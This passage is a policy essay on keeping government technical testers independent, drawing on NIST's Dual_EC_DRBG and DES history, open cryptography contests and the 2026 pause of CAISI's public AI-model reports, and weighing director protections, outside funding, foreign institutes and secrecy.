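Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the method from the final standard in 2015. It also asked its standing advisory committee for a review, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. Their July 2014 report found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and employed too few cryptographers. One of the experts, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG to leak users' keys to the agency.

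The committee recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It did not tell NIST to stop consulting the agency. In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing cryptographic standards, and their principles included openness and technical merit.

An older standard shows why a complete break with the NSA would have been a mistake, and also why NIST had good reason to distrust the agency's advice. According to the think tank IFP, NBS began a project in 1972 to develop a shared encryption standard. It chose an algorithm from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. The NSA helped with the algorithm's internal tables, and many outsiders suspected that it had planted a weakness. When academics discovered a powerful method of attack around 1990, they found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers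 had known about the attack in the 1970s and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, and by 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a key in under three days.

### Contests that anyone may attack

NIST has chosen several of its most important encryption standards in open contests. In 1997 it invited designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard from anywhere in the world, then published the 15 that qualified and asked everyone to try to break them. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's design during the first conference. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians who had no connection with American intelligence.

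The contest for encryption that can withstand quantum computers began in 2016 with 69 accepted designs. One of them, SIKE, survived until July 2022, when two researchers in Belgium found a way to break it in about an hour on a single processor core. Such contests can expose weak designs, but SIKE's flaw took years of public study to find. A design that survives may still have a flaw that nobody has found, or one that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret.

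Dual_EC_DRBG was public too, and outsiders found its weakness within about a year. But critics could only send comments, which NIST could disregard. In a contest, rival teams have a strong reason to attack each other's designs, and a designer who will not explain a suspicious number is likely to lose. NIST also has other candidates to choose from, so it can easily drop a doubtful design.

AI evaluators could run similar contests for test methods while keeping the questions secret. They could publish a proposed scoring method with a few sample tasks and reward anyone who found a way for an unsafe model to get a good score.

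### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 the White House gave CAISI an instruction much like Sheaffer's 1953 order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified review of models' hacking ability. CAISI could keep testing models and share the results within the government.

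The *Journal* linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, though no official gave this reason on the record. Some officials thought the order had simply given CAISI's work to another group, so the pause may also have been part of a struggle over who tests the models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role in AI security, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" because outside researchers learn from its findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He added that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a strong point, because a company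 cannot avoid an unsafe product if the warning is secret.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department gave no reason and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head. Unnamed sources told Axios that Fall had resigned. No public evidence shows that he left because of the pause, so his departure is not a repeat of Astin's.

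By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. This arrangement could, as its supporters think, bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But staff who report to the people responsible for the president's AI policy will find it harder to publish a result that reflects badly on that policy.

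#### What has appeared since

During the halt, CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which Congress had been asking about since August. One exception doesn't prove there is a policy, but if the government publishes results on Chinese models and withholds those on American ones, buyers will get a misleading comparison. New York's officials had the same problem with Aquella paint when they saw only the favourable report.

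Other publications do not supply the missing findings. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is separate from CAISI's work on dangerous abilities. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI. A benchmark may be useful to other testers, but it does not replace the government's own findings about a model. Scale also works for AI developers, and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of it in 2025.

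The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came three days after the *Journal*'s report. Because of the halt, outsiders had no published CAISI assessment to help them judge that dispute.

### Protecting the director and the reports

The director of NBS served at the president's pleasure in 1953, and NIST's director still does. A fixed term of, say, six years would make replacing the director after an election less normal, but it would give little protection if the president could end it early. President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey less than four years into a ten-year term. Congress could allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, but that would also protect a bad director. The Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of a consumer finance regulator in 2020, though courts might be more willing to accept one for a laboratory that regulates nobody.

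Even complete job security for its director would not have prevented the gag on NBS. Sheaffer imposed it while Astin was still in office, and it outlasted Astin's reinstatement. CAISI also had a director when its reports stopped. Congress should therefore protect publication directly by giving the director the final decision on whether to release a report. An official who wanted to block one for security reasons would have to give a reason and an expiry date in writing.

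Such a rule would be most useful at the start of a dispute, when a secretary can still back down without embarrassment. It would also give staff something definite to cite. In 1953 they had to threaten to resign, which could have set back the country's missile programme. Staff at a centre as small as CAISI cannot make a comparable threat.

### Reviewers who arrive in time

Outside reviewers did good work in both the AD-X2 and the Dual_EC_DRBG cases, but they came late, and only after a scandal. The Academy reported two months after the Post Office had dropped its case, and the cryptographers reported seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. A standing group that examined a few of CAISI's reports every year could find problems sooner and say publicly whether anyone had withheld or altered a result. Its members would need security clearances.

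Reviewers also need some independence from the director. According to Martin, the Bureau's visiting committee was not yet convinced in 1953 that Astin was the right man, and it considered using the dispute to replace him. The members defended him once they saw what was at stake. Their earlier doubts made their support more valuable than that of loyal friends, although Weeks may not have known about those doubts.

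### Money from outside the government

A tester that depends on one yearly budget is easy to punish. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would set up a private foundation to support NIST, like those Congress has created for several other agencies. The bill would provide $1.5 million a year for administration for the first five years. The foundation would raise donations to pay for things NIST finds difficult, such as competitive salaries for visiting experts and urgent tests of new AI systems. IFP calculates that existing foundations have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar, but it wants donations to add to NIST's budget rather than replace it.

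Donors may expect something in return. IFP describes two cases at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has such a foundation. In 2015 the National Football League backed out of a $16 million commitment to brain injury research after NIH chose a scientist the league did not want. In 2018 NIH cancelled a $100 million study of moderate drinking because its own staff had colluded with the alcohol industry. The EPIC Act would require yearly audits, a public list of donors and rules on conflicts of interest. These measures would help the public notice a problem, but public knowledge of the league's role as a donor did not prevent the 2015 dispute.

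The risk is greater for AI testing because the obvious donors are the companies whose models need testing. If four developers gave $20 million for CAISI's work, they would provide two-thirds of its funding. Staff would know that these developers could stop giving, which could lead to lenient results even if no developer asked for them. A compulsory fee for all large developers would be safer because none of them could withdraw it in protest.

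The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by developers or by testers the developers have chosen. That claim leaves out the government institutes, but it is closer to the truth now than it was in May because CAISI's reports are on hold.

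Neither proposal would do much about political pressure. The president appoints NIST's director, who would choose the foundation's 11 voting board members from a list supplied by the National Academies. The pressure in these cases also didn't come through funding. In 1953, more money from donors would not have released the copies of the battery report kept in the Bureau's attic.

### Institutes outside one government's control

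The best protection against political pressure is to have institutes in several countries test the same model, because this does not depend on the good behaviour of any single government. If one government stops its institute from publishing, the others still can. An American official, for example, cannot order UK AISI to withhold a report. Comparing the institutes' results also makes a biased one easy to spot, just as comparing national kilograms shows when one is off.

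Having more than one institute test a claim works only if they do the work separately. The International Organization for Standardization also adopted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which made it look better supported than it was, because the international version came from the same American source. Two institutes that used the same secret tests from the NSA would have the same problem. The dispute between NBS and MIT shows that conflicting results can confuse the public if nobody explains why they differ, so institutes should agree in advance on what to measure, then publish their results separately.

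Britain's institute needs access to models from American companies, and the British government may not want to offend Washington. It would help to have more than two capable institutes, including some in countries that host no leading AI company.

### How much to keep secret

Some secrecy about these tests is necessary, for scores as well as methods of attack. A score alone can help criminals choose which freely available model to download, so the officials who worried about this in June 2026 had a legitimate concern.

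But a hospital or a bank can use the same score to judge how urgently it needs to improve its defences. Attackers can also test a public model themselves, and they are more likely to do so than a hospital is. CAISI can usually publish the result while withholding the method of attack. Before a model's release, it may need to withhold the result too. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing, and a similar delay would suit many findings about AI.

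Secrecy about the testing rules themselves is harder to justify. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that 132 pages of records were released after a lawsuit over the government's framework for testing AI models, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The NSA's director applies the threshold for hacking ability, and the agency may want to use models that exceed that threshold in its own operations. Dual_EC_DRBG is another reason to have outside assessors check the agency's work.

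An expiry date would also have been useful for the June pause. The framework was reportedly complete by August, although other parts of the order may have taken longer. CAISI's reports were still on hold in November, and nobody had to explain why.
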